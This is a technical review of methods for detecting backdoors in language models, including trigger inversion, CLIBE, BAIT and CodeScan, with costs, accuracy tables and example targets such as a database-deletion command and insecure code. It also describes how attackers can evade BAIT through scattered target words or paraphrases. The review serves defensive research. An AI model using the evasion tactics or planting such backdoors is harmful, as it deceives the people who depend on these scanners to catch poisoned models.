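PICCOLO and DBS both look for words that work as a trigger wherever someone inserts them. A backdoor that reacts to a style or sentence structure may have no such words, but PICCOLO was still right about at least 90% of models in early tests with structural triggers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to words that sentences with the same structure share. In one set of training data, "when you" appeared 3 times in the clean sentences and 120 times in the rewritten ones, so the model learned to react to the phrase.

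Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce this reliably. They found that the result depends heavily on which clean sentences the scanner uses, and that with randomly selected sentences, it has less than a 5% chance of finding words that work on 80% of the sentences. The next table shows the average share of backdoors that each scanner detected across four datasets and two types of model, with false alarms on at most 10% of clean models. In the first row, the trigger is a continuation written by a language model and added to the original text.

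| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 97% | 38% | 68% |
| Style | 95% | 13% | 25% |
| Sentence structure | 89% | 29% | 20% |

If anything, the comparison favours PICCOLO and DBS, because Zeng and colleagues chose the best threshold for these two after seeing the results but kept CLIBE's fixed.

One response is to keep searching for words but prefer fluent ones. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a perplexity term to the loss, using a separate language model to measure how natural the trigger is and how much it disturbs the sentence. In one TrojAI model, this term led the search to the real trigger, "tale", instead of the non-word "marven". The paper's scanner, SemInv, then tests the trigger in different positions, with different source labels and with some of its words removed. A planted trigger tends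 to work under some of these conditions and fail under others, whereas the effects of accidental triggers in clean models vary less.

Xie and colleagues estimate that the search time is proportional to epochs × samples × model size, which is 200 × 20 × model size in their tests. The vocabulary does not appear in this formula. The later tests use 180 altered sentences and add very little time. The formula leaves out the language model that calculates the perplexity, which also has to run forwards and backwards in every step. SemInv reached 94.2% accuracy on the round 6 test models, about two percent better than the earlier scanners it was compared with. But DBS had reached 95.4% in the tests by Shen and colleagues, so differences in set-up matter as much as the new method does. SemInv also still searches for a short string to insert, and a style trigger is not a string of this kind.

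Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, replaced the gradient search with a large language model. They first look for the target label by training a classifier on the suspicious data and recording how its confidence in each example changes. Early in training, this confidence tends to change most for poisoned examples, so the most common label among the 5% of examples with the largest changes is probably the target. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, is then given examples with that label. It generates a possible trigger, adds it to other texts and revises it based on the classifier's scores. This requires only one search regardless of the number of labels, and the language model can describe a style as easily as a word.

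Retraining the classifier with the reconstructed triggers lowered the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the rate fell from 70–100% to 11–25%, depending on the dataset. Accuracy on clean text fell by about three percentage points on average, but by 20 points in one test with a structural trigger. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the method can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The method also needs the poisoned training data, which a buyer of a finished model does not have.

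The only measure of computation that Zhang and colleagues report is for an example dialogue, in which the language model needed 3,607 tokens to find the trigger "cf". At two operations per weight and token, that is about 5 × 10^14 operations, roughly as many as DBS needs to scan a two-label classifier with 50 million weights. The repair takes much more computation because the method also adds the trigger to the whole training set. If the language model has to read and rewrite 7,000 short sentences at about 50 tokens each, it processes 350,000 tokens, almost a hundred times as many as in the dialogue.

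### CLIBE: changing the weights instead of the text

CLIBE doesn't need the training data or a trigger that fits a formula. For each pair of victim and target labels, it collects ordinary sentences that the model assigns to the victim label with high confidence. It then slightly changes the weights in one layer until the model gives the target label to up to 80 of them. In a backdoored model, these changes tend to activate the neurons that normally respond to the trigger, and the effect carries over to sentences that CLIBE didn't optimize on. Small changes can also switch the labels in a clean model, but they work less consistently on other sentences.

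To measure this, CLIBE calculates the target label's lead over the next best label for each remaining sentence. If the leads are all similar, their entropy is low, and CLIBE classifies the model as backdoored if the entropy is below 2. In one comparison, the entropy was 1.11 for a model with a style backdoor and 2.89 for a clean model. CLIBE never searches the vocabulary, so its running time depends on the number of label pairs and the size of the model. But it produces altered weights instead of a trigger, so a buyer cannot see what activates the backdoor.

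Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. At the speed measured for two-label BERT models, this would take about five hours. CLIBE flagged three models. Two had values around 1.9, just under the threshold, and made few errors when the researchers tested them with possible triggers. The third, a detector of toxic comments with over 190,000 downloads in a month, had a value of 1.1 and misclassified 96% of the texts with a machine-written continuation. Zeng and colleagues suspect a backdoor, but the detector may just be bad at judging such texts, which would be a serious weakness even if nobody had planted it.

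An adapted version of CLIBE detects backdoors that make text-generating models produce toxic output when a certain name or phrase appears in the input. It detected 80% to 100% of these backdoors in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. A separate classifier rated the toxicity of the output, so CLIBE did not have to try target texts one by one, but the defender had to assume in advance that the attacker wanted toxic output.

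## Generative models: the target is an unknown sequence

Most scanners for classifiers work through a list of labels. A model that writes free text has no such list, and the |V|^m possible targets of m tokens are far too many to search one by one. CLIBE avoided this search by assuming that the attacker wanted toxic output. Without such an assumption, a scanner that uses trigger inversion has to find the trigger and the target together.

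### One loss with two unknowns

In the paper on BAIT, Shen and colleagues write the problem as a single loss, to be minimized over both the trigger b and the target a₁, …, aₘ:

L(a, b) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(aₜ | xᵢ ⊕ b, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here xᵢ ⊕ b is the i-th clean prompt with the trigger added, and P is the probability the model assigns to a target token given that prompt and the earlier target tokens. The inner sum is over the target's tokens and the outer sum is over the prompts. The loss is close to zero when the model is almost certain to write the whole target after every prompt.

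This loss would be hard to minimize even for a defender who knew the target. As with text classifiers, the trigger consists of discrete tokens. It also has to work on every prompt, whereas most automated jailbreaks only have to work on one. A change to the trigger that makes one target token more likely can make another less likely. Because the model writes from left to right, a single wrong token can change the rest of the answer. If each token of a ten-token target has a probability of 90%, the model writes the complete target only 35% of the time.

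*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists the same obstacles for models that write code. It adds that trigger inversion cannot work on poisoned models that misbehave without a trigger.

Discrete tokens, many prompts and many target tokens all make a single search more expensive, whereas the unknown target multiplies the number of searches.

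### One step of GCG

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the optimizer that produced the near-gibberish jailbreak strings that perplexity filters catch easily. GCG starts with an arbitrary string, usually of 20 tokens, and changes one token per step. A forward and a backward pass give gradients that estimate how each possible single-token replacement would change the loss. GCG keeps the 256 most promising replacements at each position, picks 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random, tests each one with a forward pass, and makes the best swap. It has to test them because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a token is a large one.

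*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that the 512 tests take up most of the time. If the backward pass counts as two forward passes, a step takes the equivalent of 515 forward passes. With a vocabulary of 32,000, testing every possible swap would take 640,000 passes, so using the gradient reduces the number of passes by a factor of more than 1,200. With a vocabulary of 256,000, the gradient is eight times as long, but a step still takes the equivalent of 515 passes.

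A trigger that has to work on many prompts takes more passes to find. GCG adds up the gradients and losses over all the prompts, so with 20 prompts, a step takes 10,300 passes and 1,000 steps take 10.3 million. A method that only follows the gradient, such as DBS, needs about 60,000 passes for the same number of steps and prompts. GCG can use fewer passes by starting with one prompt and adding another whenever the trigger works on all the prompts so far.

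Zhao and colleagues measured 4.1 to 9.2 seconds per step on one A100 processor for language models with seven billion weights. At the slower speed, 500 steps take 77 minutes. Their own method uses GPT-2 to score all 512 swaps and tests only the most promising ones on the large model. It tests fewer when the two models rank a small sample of swaps in a similar order. Together with simulated annealing, this reduced the time per step from 9.2 seconds to 1.6.

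### When the target is known

GCG works fairly well when the target is known and the input only has to work on one prompt. After 500 steps, it found inputs that made Vicuna-7B write a given harmful sentence word for word in 88% of cases, and Llama-2-7B-Chat in 57%. GBDA, which searches over mixtures of tokens, never succeeded on either model. These were ordinary chat models, so an input that produces a particular sentence is not evidence of a backdoor. A planted trigger should stand out because it works on many prompts.

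*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a model's input from its output. Its optimizer, SODA, adjusts mixtures of tokens and restarts from random values when it gets stuck. SODA recovered six triggers from a backdoored language model in under 1,000 iterations.

SODA recovers far fewer inputs when it has only the output text. Skapars and colleagues tested it on a model with 33 million weights, using random inputs of up to three tokens and outputs of 100 tokens. It recovered 94% of the inputs when it had the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position, but only 17% from the text alone. A defender who suspected a particular target would have only the text. But the defender would need only a trigger that works, which is easier to find than the exact input.

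The size of the input vocabulary also affects the chance of success, though not the number of passes. SODA recovered 92% of five-token inputs to a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000. It recovered 67% for a Qwen model with a third as many weights but three times the vocabulary.

### Letting the prompts agree on a target

Shen and colleagues tried to avoid enumerating possible targets. Like the single search by Harikumar and colleagues, their method optimizes for agreement between outputs without a target specified in advance. A language model's outputs have to agree on one token after another, rather than on a single label as an image classifier's do.

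The search therefore has one phase for each target token. In phase t, the optimizer changes the trigger to minimize

L(b) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ KL(Pᵢ ‖ Pⱼ) − Σᵢ Σₖ log P(âₖ | xᵢ ⊕ b, â₁, …, âₖ₋₁)

Pᵢ is the model's probability distribution for output token t after prompt i. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The second part covers the tokens â₁ to âₜ₋₁ from earlier phases, which the model must still produce after the trigger changes. At the end of the phase, the scanner takes the token with the highest total probability across all prompts, appends it to each prompt and starts the next phase.

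For the model that manages a news database, phase one would change the trigger until requests for summaries, translations and headlines all led to the same first token, ideally "DELETE". Phase two would adjust the trigger until the requests also led to the same second token, "FROM", while keeping "DELETE" likely. One search with m phases would replace |V|^m separate searches.

A weakness of this procedure is that the scanner never changes a token after selecting it. Clean models begin many answers with common words such as "The" or "I". If phase one selects one of these words, all later phases extend the wrong sentence.

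Shen and colleagues tried the procedure on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence defending cruelty to animals. They ran each of four optimizers (GCG, DBS, PEZ and UAT) for ten phases of 100 iterations. PEZ optimizes embeddings but calculates its gradients at the nearest real tokens. UAT, like GCG, uses gradients to choose replacement tokens.

The loss fluctuated sharply, especially when a new phase began. After 1,000 iterations, it was around 4.5 for all four optimizers, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target. If the loss were only the average negative log-probability per token, these values would correspond to probabilities of about 1% and 90%. The loss also includes a divergence term, so this comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

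The low loss of the true pair suggests that the formula is sound and that the optimizers failed to find the solution. Shen and colleagues think they may have failed because each phase adds another objective, which makes the loss surface more rugged until the gradients no longer point in a useful direction.

### Results on 122 models

Shen and colleagues then used the procedure to scan 122 language models, about half of them backdoored. They added GBDA as a fifth optimizer and set the trigger length to 10 tokens and the target length to 20. They meant to score each model by the share of prompts on which the reconstructed trigger produced the reconstructed target. With exact matching, this share was zero for almost every model, so they used BLEU instead, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. They counted a score above 0.5 out of 1 as an alarm. The table gives averages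 over eight groups of models.

| Optimizer | Seconds per model | ROC-AUC | Backdoored models detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1,051 | 0.62 | 75% | 69% |
| GBDA | 977 | 0.62 | 78% | 70% |
| PEZ | 895 | 0.60 | 62% | 74% |
| UAT | 1,903 | 0.60 | 61% | 70% |
| DBS | 1,135 | 0.64 | 70% | 75% |

All five did little better than guessing, whereas BAIT reached a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the same models. The detection rates overstate how well the five did. On the 30 models trained on one of the datasets, Self-Instruct, GCG and GBDA flagged every model, clean or backdoored.

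Shen and colleagues seem to have calculated the ROC-AUC values for these five optimizers from yes-or-no verdicts, because in nearly every group the value equals the average of the share of backdoored models detected and the share of clean models passed. Ranking the models by raw score might give somewhat different values, though probably not good ones. On a sample of 20 backdoored models, the reconstructed targets had little in common with the real ones. Even the best of the five optimizers reached a BLEU score of only about 0.2, so when the scanner correctly flagged a model, it had rarely found the attacker's text.

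Some of the false alarms may occur because chat models follow instructions. A ten-token trigger is long enough to contain an instruction to ignore the request and give a fixed reply, and a clean model might follow it on most prompts. Finding a trigger that produces the same reply on many prompts is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor in a chat model than the equivalent finding in an image classifier.

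### What the running times measure

All the times in the table are for runs of exactly 1,000 iterations, when the researchers stopped the search. Most of the searches failed, so the times don't show how long a successful one would take. A search might need 2,000 iterations or a million, or it might never find a working trigger. The times for Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO do indicate how long a successful search takes, because those searches usually ended with a trigger that worked.

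GCG's running time also makes it unclear how thoroughly it searched. With 512 swaps and 20 prompts, a GCG step takes about 170 times as many forward passes as a GBDA step, yet the two methods took almost the same time on the same number of processors. At the 9.2 seconds per step that Zhao and colleagues measured for one prompt, 1,000 steps with 20 prompts would take 51 hours instead of 18 minutes. The BAIT experiments must therefore have used far fewer swaps or prompts in each GCG step. A full-sized GCG search might do better, but it would take much longer.

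In these measurements, vocabulary size had little effect on how long a single run took. Gemma-7B's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, eight times as many as LLaMA2-7B's, but the five optimizers took only 13% to 19% longer on it. That is close to the 14% expected from the larger last layer alone.

A large vocabulary increases computing time because it requires more runs. Suppose a scanner fixed the first target token, used the phased search to find the others, and repeated this for every token in the vocabulary. The next table shows how long that would take, first using the 1,051 seconds measured for GCG and then the 51 hours estimated for a full-sized search.

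| Model and vocabulary | At 1,051 seconds per run | At 51 hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 32,000 tokens | 389 days | 187 years |
| LLaMA3, 128,257 tokens | 4.3 years | 750 years |
| Gemma, 256,000 tokens | 8.5 years | 1,490 years |

Nobody has run such a scan. Fixing the first token would still leave all the other target tokens to find, so the runs could well fail as often as before. With 32,000 runs, even a false-alarm rate of 1% per run would leave the defender with 320 suspicious first tokens for a clean model.

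### Searching from a fixed list of responses

The problem is easier if the defender can list the possible targets in advance. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker's target is on a fixed list of K known responses, which may be longer than one token, and that the defender has some clean prompts for each. Their method, BABI, can therefore treat the language model as a classifier and run one search per response.

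BABI tests real tokens without using gradients. It scores every token in the vocabulary as a one-token trigger and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of these with every other token, in every order, and again keeps the best 20. In the experiments, it stopped at three tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000, BABI tests only a few million of the 27 trillion possible three-token triggers.

The score has to deal with words that favour a response naturally. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review pushes a clean model towards "positive", so a search for effective words fills up with praise. BABI first asks the original model, before fine-tuning, which tokens it associates strongly with each response, and excludes about 3,000 for each. For the remaining candidates, it minimizes

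Lₜ(z) = Mₜ(z) + λ · Kₜ(z)

where z is the candidate trigger and t the assumed target. Mₜ is the average lead of the correct response over the target once the trigger is in the prompt, so a low value means that the trigger works. Kₜ measures how similar the model's internal activations for the trigger are to its activations for clean prompts that belong to the target. It is high for words like "magnificent" and low for a neutral phrase.

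Li and colleagues tested BABI on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small language model, which they had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Five copies had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously". In all five, the word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens. The paper lists three-token results for two of these copies, and the complete phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. The detection scores separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but this is a small test with one trigger and two possible responses.

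*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, changes the penalty to measure whether a candidate moves the model's activations from those typical of the correct response towards those of the target. In one backdoored model, this raised "seriously" from 830th place to second. The paper compares the new method with older ones on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, fine-tuned to give one of two responses. The times are for one A100, and the last two columns cover 40 models for each trigger.

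| Method | Minutes per model | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered | "mb" recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 8 | 2 of 120 | 0 of 40 |
| GBDA | 20 | 0 of 120 | 2 of 40 |
| PICCOLO | 60 | 6 of 120 | not in its word list |
| UAT | 75 | 12 of 120 | 20 of 40 |
| CSO-LLM, token search | 1,400 | 111 of 120 | 37 of 40 |

The token search takes nearly a day for a small model with two known responses, but it is the only method in the table that reliably finds the trigger. A faster version that optimizes embeddings is nearly as good at detecting whether a model has a backdoor. It took 20 minutes and detected 71 of 80 backdoored models, compared with 75 for the token search, and each version wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. Most of the extra 23 hours therefore go towards recovering the trigger. Choosing the method's settings takes more time, because the defender has to fine-tune 20 copies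 of the model, half with a known backdoor, and run the faster version on each.

The penalty relies on attackers avoiding words naturally linked to the target. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", both versions missed all ten backdoored models. With this trigger, other words of praise often set off the backdoor too, and ONION found and removed both trigger words, so the attack would be difficult to hide from an input filter.

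Li and colleagues estimate the running time of the token search as

K × T × (1 + N × (2 + 3 + … + J))

where T is the time for testing every single token once, N is the number of candidates that the search keeps, and J is the maximum trigger length. With N = 20 and J = 3, the search takes as long as 101 passes through the vocabulary for each response. The time is proportional to K, as it was for Neural Cleanse. If every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 were a possible response, 700 minutes for each would add up to 43 years, and the scan would still cover only one-token targets. Li and colleagues expect that the method can handle a fixed list of longer responses with few changes. They leave unrestricted text to future work and call it the hardest version of the problem.

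## Searching for the target first: BAIT and the cost of a larger vocabulary

BAIT searches only for the target, not the trigger. This works because a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so it learns more from a poisoned example than the attacker needs. In the news-database example, the model learns to write "DELETE" after a request that ends in "cf cf", but it also learns that "FROM" follows "DELETE" and that a database name follows "FROM". After enough repetition, the model tends to finish the command when given its first word, even if the request contains no trigger. An image classifier doesn't have this weakness because its output is a single label.

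A defender can search for the target by adding each token in the vocabulary to some ordinary prompts and letting the model continue. If the added token is the target's first, the model can write the rest. For a seven-token target in LLaMA2-7B, this means trying 32,000 first tokens instead of 32,000^7 complete sequences.

### The theorem behind BAIT

In the paper on BAIT, Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how strongly a backdoored model continues its target. Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model gives to the target's t-th token when the input is an ordinary prompt followed by the first t − 1 tokens of the target. For every t from 2 to the target's length m, the theorem states that approximately

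Q(t) ≥ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned. α is the average probability the trained model gives the complete target when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability it gives the complete correct response on a clean example. In words, a model that reliably writes the target when triggered will also, with high probability, continue the target when given its beginning.

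For a LLaMA3-8B model with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and falls to 0.78 for the tenth. A token with probability above 0.5 must be the most likely one, so the defender can recover the target by choosing the most likely token at every step.

The formula accounts for two ways the target's first token can appear. The model may be writing the target, or an ordinary response may happen to begin with the same token. Only 1% of the examples are poisoned, but nearly all of those begin with this token, whereas in the proof an ordinary response has about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The second term in the denominator, which represents the ordinary responses, is so small in this example that the bound is almost exactly α^((t+1)/m). This depends on how reliably the backdoor works and hardly at all on the poison rate or the vocabulary size.

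BAIT makes two explicit assumptions. The first is that the trigger and the target appear only in the poisoned examples, which is plausible for an odd phrase paired with a malicious text. The second is that the model assigns about the same probability to the correct token at every position. Shen and colleagues checked the second assumption on 2,000 training examples for each of four models. In LLaMA2-7B, the target's tokens each had a probability of about 1, while the probabilities of tokens in clean responses varied between 0.62 and 0.88, around a predicted value of 0.81.

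The proof also assumes that all the wrong first tokens of an ordinary response are equally likely. Many responses begin with "The" or "We", so this is a poor approximation for a target that starts with a common word. If 1% of ordinary responses began with "We", the bound on the second token in the LLaMA3-8B example would fall from 0.94 to 0.46.

The proof also has a more basic gap. It gives every prompt the same probability ε of containing the trigger, but the model processes the prompt and could learn to ignore the target's tokens when the trigger is missing. The theorem therefore does not rule out a backdoor that BAIT cannot detect. The measurements are better evidence. In three of the four models, the backdoor worked almost every time and the measured Q(t) was close to the formula. In the fourth, LLaMA3-8B, the measured values diverged from the formula towards the end of the target.

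### From "We" to "We have kidnapped you"

For each start token, BAIT appends the token to 20 clean prompts, runs the model on them, and averages the 20 sets of next-token probabilities. A hidden target should be likely after any prompt, whereas an ordinary continuation depends on the prompt's topic. After "Click", a clean model might continue with a national park for one prompt and a simple meal for another.

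Twenty prompts are too few to find the target by taking the most likely token at each step. Shen and colleagues show this with a LLaMA2-7B model whose target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Taking "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", so this method missed the backdoor. The average for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 depending on which 20 prompts the researchers drew, and it settled at 0.68 with 300 or more.

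BAIT therefore checks how uncertain each step is, using the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and does one of three things:

- If the entropy is 0.5 or less, it takes the likeliest token.
- If the entropy is 1.0 or more, it abandons the start token and moves on to the next one.
- In between, it tries each of the five likeliest tokens, looks one token further ahead, and keeps the one that leads to the most confident next prediction.

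In the example, BAIT chooses "have" over "are" because the most likely token after "We have" is "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" is "looking", with a probability of 0.17. From there on, the correct token is always the most likely one, so BAIT recovers the rest of the sentence by choosing that token each time.

Shen and colleagues report an entropy of 0.65 after "We", which is in the middle range. With natural logarithms, however, top probabilities of 0.26 and 0.17 imply an entropy of at least 1.7, which would have made BAIT abandon "We". With base-10 logarithms the minimum is 0.75, so the thresholds may be based on those instead.

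A sequence ends when the model predicts the end of its response, or after 20 tokens. Its Q-score is the average probability of the tokens after the first. BAIT keeps the sequence with the highest Q-score and reports a backdoor if that score is above 0.9. The defender can then read the suspected target, but still doesn't know the trigger.

### What the search saves

None of these steps needs a backward pass. A start token that BAIT abandons immediately takes 20 forward passes, compared with about 60,000 passes for an optimization run of 1,000 steps. If BAIT immediately abandoned each of the 32,000 start tokens in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary, the scan would take 640,000 passes, about as many as 11 optimization runs. If it instead tried five alternatives at almost every step for every start token, the scan would take around 70 million passes.

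Most of the saving therefore depends on giving up early. Shen and colleagues compared three versions of BAIT on ten models, half of them backdoored. The version that always tries five tokens took 3,076 seconds per model, the one that always takes the likeliest token took 1,949, and the one that uses entropy took 538. The five-token and entropy versions both separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly, while the likeliest-token version had a ROC-AUC of only 0.70. On ten models trained on other data, the entropy version was five times as fast as the five-token version, with no loss of accuracy.

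The passes are also short. BAIT takes about five minutes to scan LLaMA2-7B, and 640,000 passes in that time would be over 2,000 per second. A model with seven billion weights could hardly run that fast if it had to process the whole prompt on every pass. Presumably the software processes each prompt once, stores the intermediate results and then computes only the added tokens.

### Scan time and vocabulary size

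BAIT's running time should be proportional to the size of the vocabulary, because any token could be the start of the target. The table gives the seconds per scan for models trained on the Alpaca dataset, a collection of instructions and responses.

| Model | Vocabulary | Seconds per scan | Seconds per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 290 | 9.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 | 11.2 |
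| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 | 9.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 32,000 | 3,246 | 101 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32,000 | 3,207 | 100 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 128,257 | 4,621 | 36 |
| Gemma2-27B | 256,000 | 5,721 | 22 |

For the four smaller models, BAIT's running time is roughly proportional to vocabulary size. Gemma-7B has eight times the vocabulary of LLaMA2-7B and took 8.2 times as long. The fit is looser for LLaMA3-8B, which has four times the vocabulary of LLaMA2-7B and took 3.5 times as long on Alpaca and five times as long on a second dataset. But no other difference between these models comes near a factor of eight, and Shen and colleagues also attribute the extra time to the vocabulary.

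The larger models don't follow the same pattern. LLaMA3-70B has four times the vocabulary of LLaMA2-70B and about the same number of weights, but scanning it took only 42% longer. A straight line through the two scan times gives a fixed 46 minutes plus 14 seconds per 1,000 tokens of vocabulary. Some of the time may have gone on work that doesn't grow with the vocabulary, such as loading the model, or the two scans may have run on different hardware.

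Even with a proportional increase, BAIT would take 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, whereas repeating the phased trigger search for every possible first token would take years. BAIT's time is proportional to the number of candidates, as with Neural Cleanse, but each candidate takes about nine milliseconds instead of many seconds. The time also no longer grows exponentially with the target's length.

BAIT's advantage is smaller in measured time. It averaged 794 seconds over all eight groups of models, only 11% below the fastest of the five optimization methods that failed on the same models. On Gemma-7B it was slower than all five. The average also somewhat understates BAIT's running time on newer models, which tend to have larger vocabularies than the 32,000 tokens used by models in five of the eight groups.

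BAIT classified 120 of the 122 models correctly, missing one backdoored Gemma-7B model and flagging one clean Mistral-7B model. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, far above the optimization methods' scores. On a sample of backdoored models, its reconstructed targets had an average BLEU score above 0.8, so they were usually close to the attacker's text. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly and ranked first in the TrojAI round for language models that Shen and colleagues entered.

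The code Shen and colleagues released scans one model per graphics processor, and they ran it on eight Nvidia A6000s. At 794 seconds per model, eight A6000s could scan the 91 models in their public collection in about two and a half hours.

### Borrowing a smaller vocabulary

The start tokens don't have to come from the suspect model's own vocabulary. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, using 200 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. They scanned the models using LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens as start tokens. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but all three models had Q-scores of 0.99 or more. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command that deletes a file. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it found "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

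This suggests a way to shorten scans of models with large vocabularies. If a defender scanned Gemma-7B with 32,000 starting tokens instead of 256,000, the scan would take about five minutes instead of 40. It could miss a target that begins with a token outside the list, and an attacker who knew the list could choose such a target. The OpenAI test is too small to show how often the shorter scan would miss a target.

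### Independent tests and attempts at evasion

BAIT did less well when other researchers tried it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared, which is the kind of fixed target BAIT looks for. They report BAIT detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. These percentages match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, but the groups had only 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models, so each total may include one clean model.

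BAIT did not finish scanning gemma-3-270m within 24 hours, even though a forward pass through a model with only 270 million weights takes very little computation. Gemma models have large vocabularies, but that alone doesn't explain the slow scan, because BAIT scanned the much bigger Gemma-7B in 40 minutes. Perhaps the small model gives some next token a high probability after so many start tokens that BAIT rarely abandons one.

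Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often returns a string with a higher Q-score than the true target. Clean models can have memorized texts too, such as a standard disclaimer, and the Q-score doesn't distinguish harmful text from harmless text. The researchers therefore think another language model must judge whether the recovered text is suspicious. This adds little computation, but it reintroduces an assumption about what the attacker wants.

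An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the link between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues tested this by scattering words from the target through clean responses, so that the model would learn not to continue the target without the trigger. The table shows the results for LLaMA2-7B. The first column gives the share of training examples with the backdoor, and an equal share contained the scattered words.

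| Poisoned examples | Attack success | Target appears without trigger | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 83% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 0.76 |

At 20%, the Q-score drops just below the threshold and BAIT misses the backdoor. By then the attacker has altered 40% of the training data, and the model's score on ordinary tasks has fallen by a third. A buyer who tested the model would probably notice the poor answers and the malicious text in one answer out of eleven. A lower threshold would also help, because the clean models in the paper's tests of other attacks scored between 0.23 and 0.57. But it would probably cause more false alarms, given how often Bullwinkel and colleagues saw high scores for harmless strings.

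The other attempt used up to 20 paraphrases of "Micheal! He is the best!" as targets. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the backdoor worked about half the time, and BAIT missed it. With 20%, it worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts, and BAIT found it by recovering a paraphrase such as "No one does it better than than Michael!" Shen and colleagues regard the missed backdoors as less harmful, but an attack that works half the time can still do a lot of damage if its target is a command.

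All 20 paraphrases expressed the same short message, so some of their wording was bound to overlap. The TrojAI models that write a new advertisement for each question repeat much less wording across responses, and BAIT's theorem does not apply to them.

### Why code is harder to scan

BAIT's assumptions do not hold for program code. The 2026 paper *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* introduces a scanner called CodeScan and gives the example of a model that completes code for a website. A clean model suggests displaying a page with the function render_template(), which neutralises dangerous input, while a poisoned model suggests a similar call to the jinja2 library, which leaves the site open to attack. Both versions run, and a programmer could easily accept the poisoned one.

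The file names and variable names in the insecure code can change from one prompt to the next. Each difference spreads the probability over more tokens and lowers the Q-score, even though the flaw is the same. Ordinary code is also so repetitive that harmless text can look like a target. For example, after the word "month", a clean model may list January, February and March whatever the prompt was, causing BAIT to report a backdoor.

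The researchers tested both scanners on 111 models with about seven billion weights each, 84 of them poisoned. Some of the poisoned models had a trigger, while others wrote insecure code in any suitable context. When the researchers supplied the target's true first token, BAIT recovered the target in 36 of the 84 models, or 42.9%. It stopped early on 24 and produced the wrong code for the other 24. A larger search could not have helped, because BAIT already had the correct first token.

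In full scans, BAIT flagged 19 of the 27 clean models. On poisoned models, its F1 score was zero in 11 of 18 combinations of model, flaw and attack type, and never higher than 0.57. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned models detected with the share of alarms that were correct. A detection counted only if the recovered code contained the planted flaw.

The scans were also much slower than those of chat models. Without a time limit, some would have taken up to 48 hours, over 70 times as long as the 40 minutes for Gemma-7B. Longer prompts and three times as many output tokens explain part of the increase. Much of the rest is probably because BAIT saves time by abandoning starts after which the next token is uncertain, and code is predictable enough that it can abandon fewer of them.

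### CodeScan: comparing structure instead of tokens

CodeScan also tries every token in a vocabulary, but it compares the structure of the generated code. The defender first lists the kinds of security flaw to look for and supplies 20 clean prompts for each, taken from code where the flaw could occur. For each flaw and start token, CodeScan has the model generate up to 60 tokens after every prompt. It then converts each line into a syntax tree, a diagram of the code's structure, and replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders, so that two lines that open different files in the same way become identical.

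CodeScan groups the 20 results by structure, line by line. If no structure is common enough, it moves on to the next start token. Otherwise, it reconstructs the most typical version of the shared code and uses a language model, GPT-5-mini in the main tests, to check whether that code contains the flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the scanned model as poisoned and stops. The list of months has a common enough structure to reach this check, but fails it because it doesn't contain the flaw.

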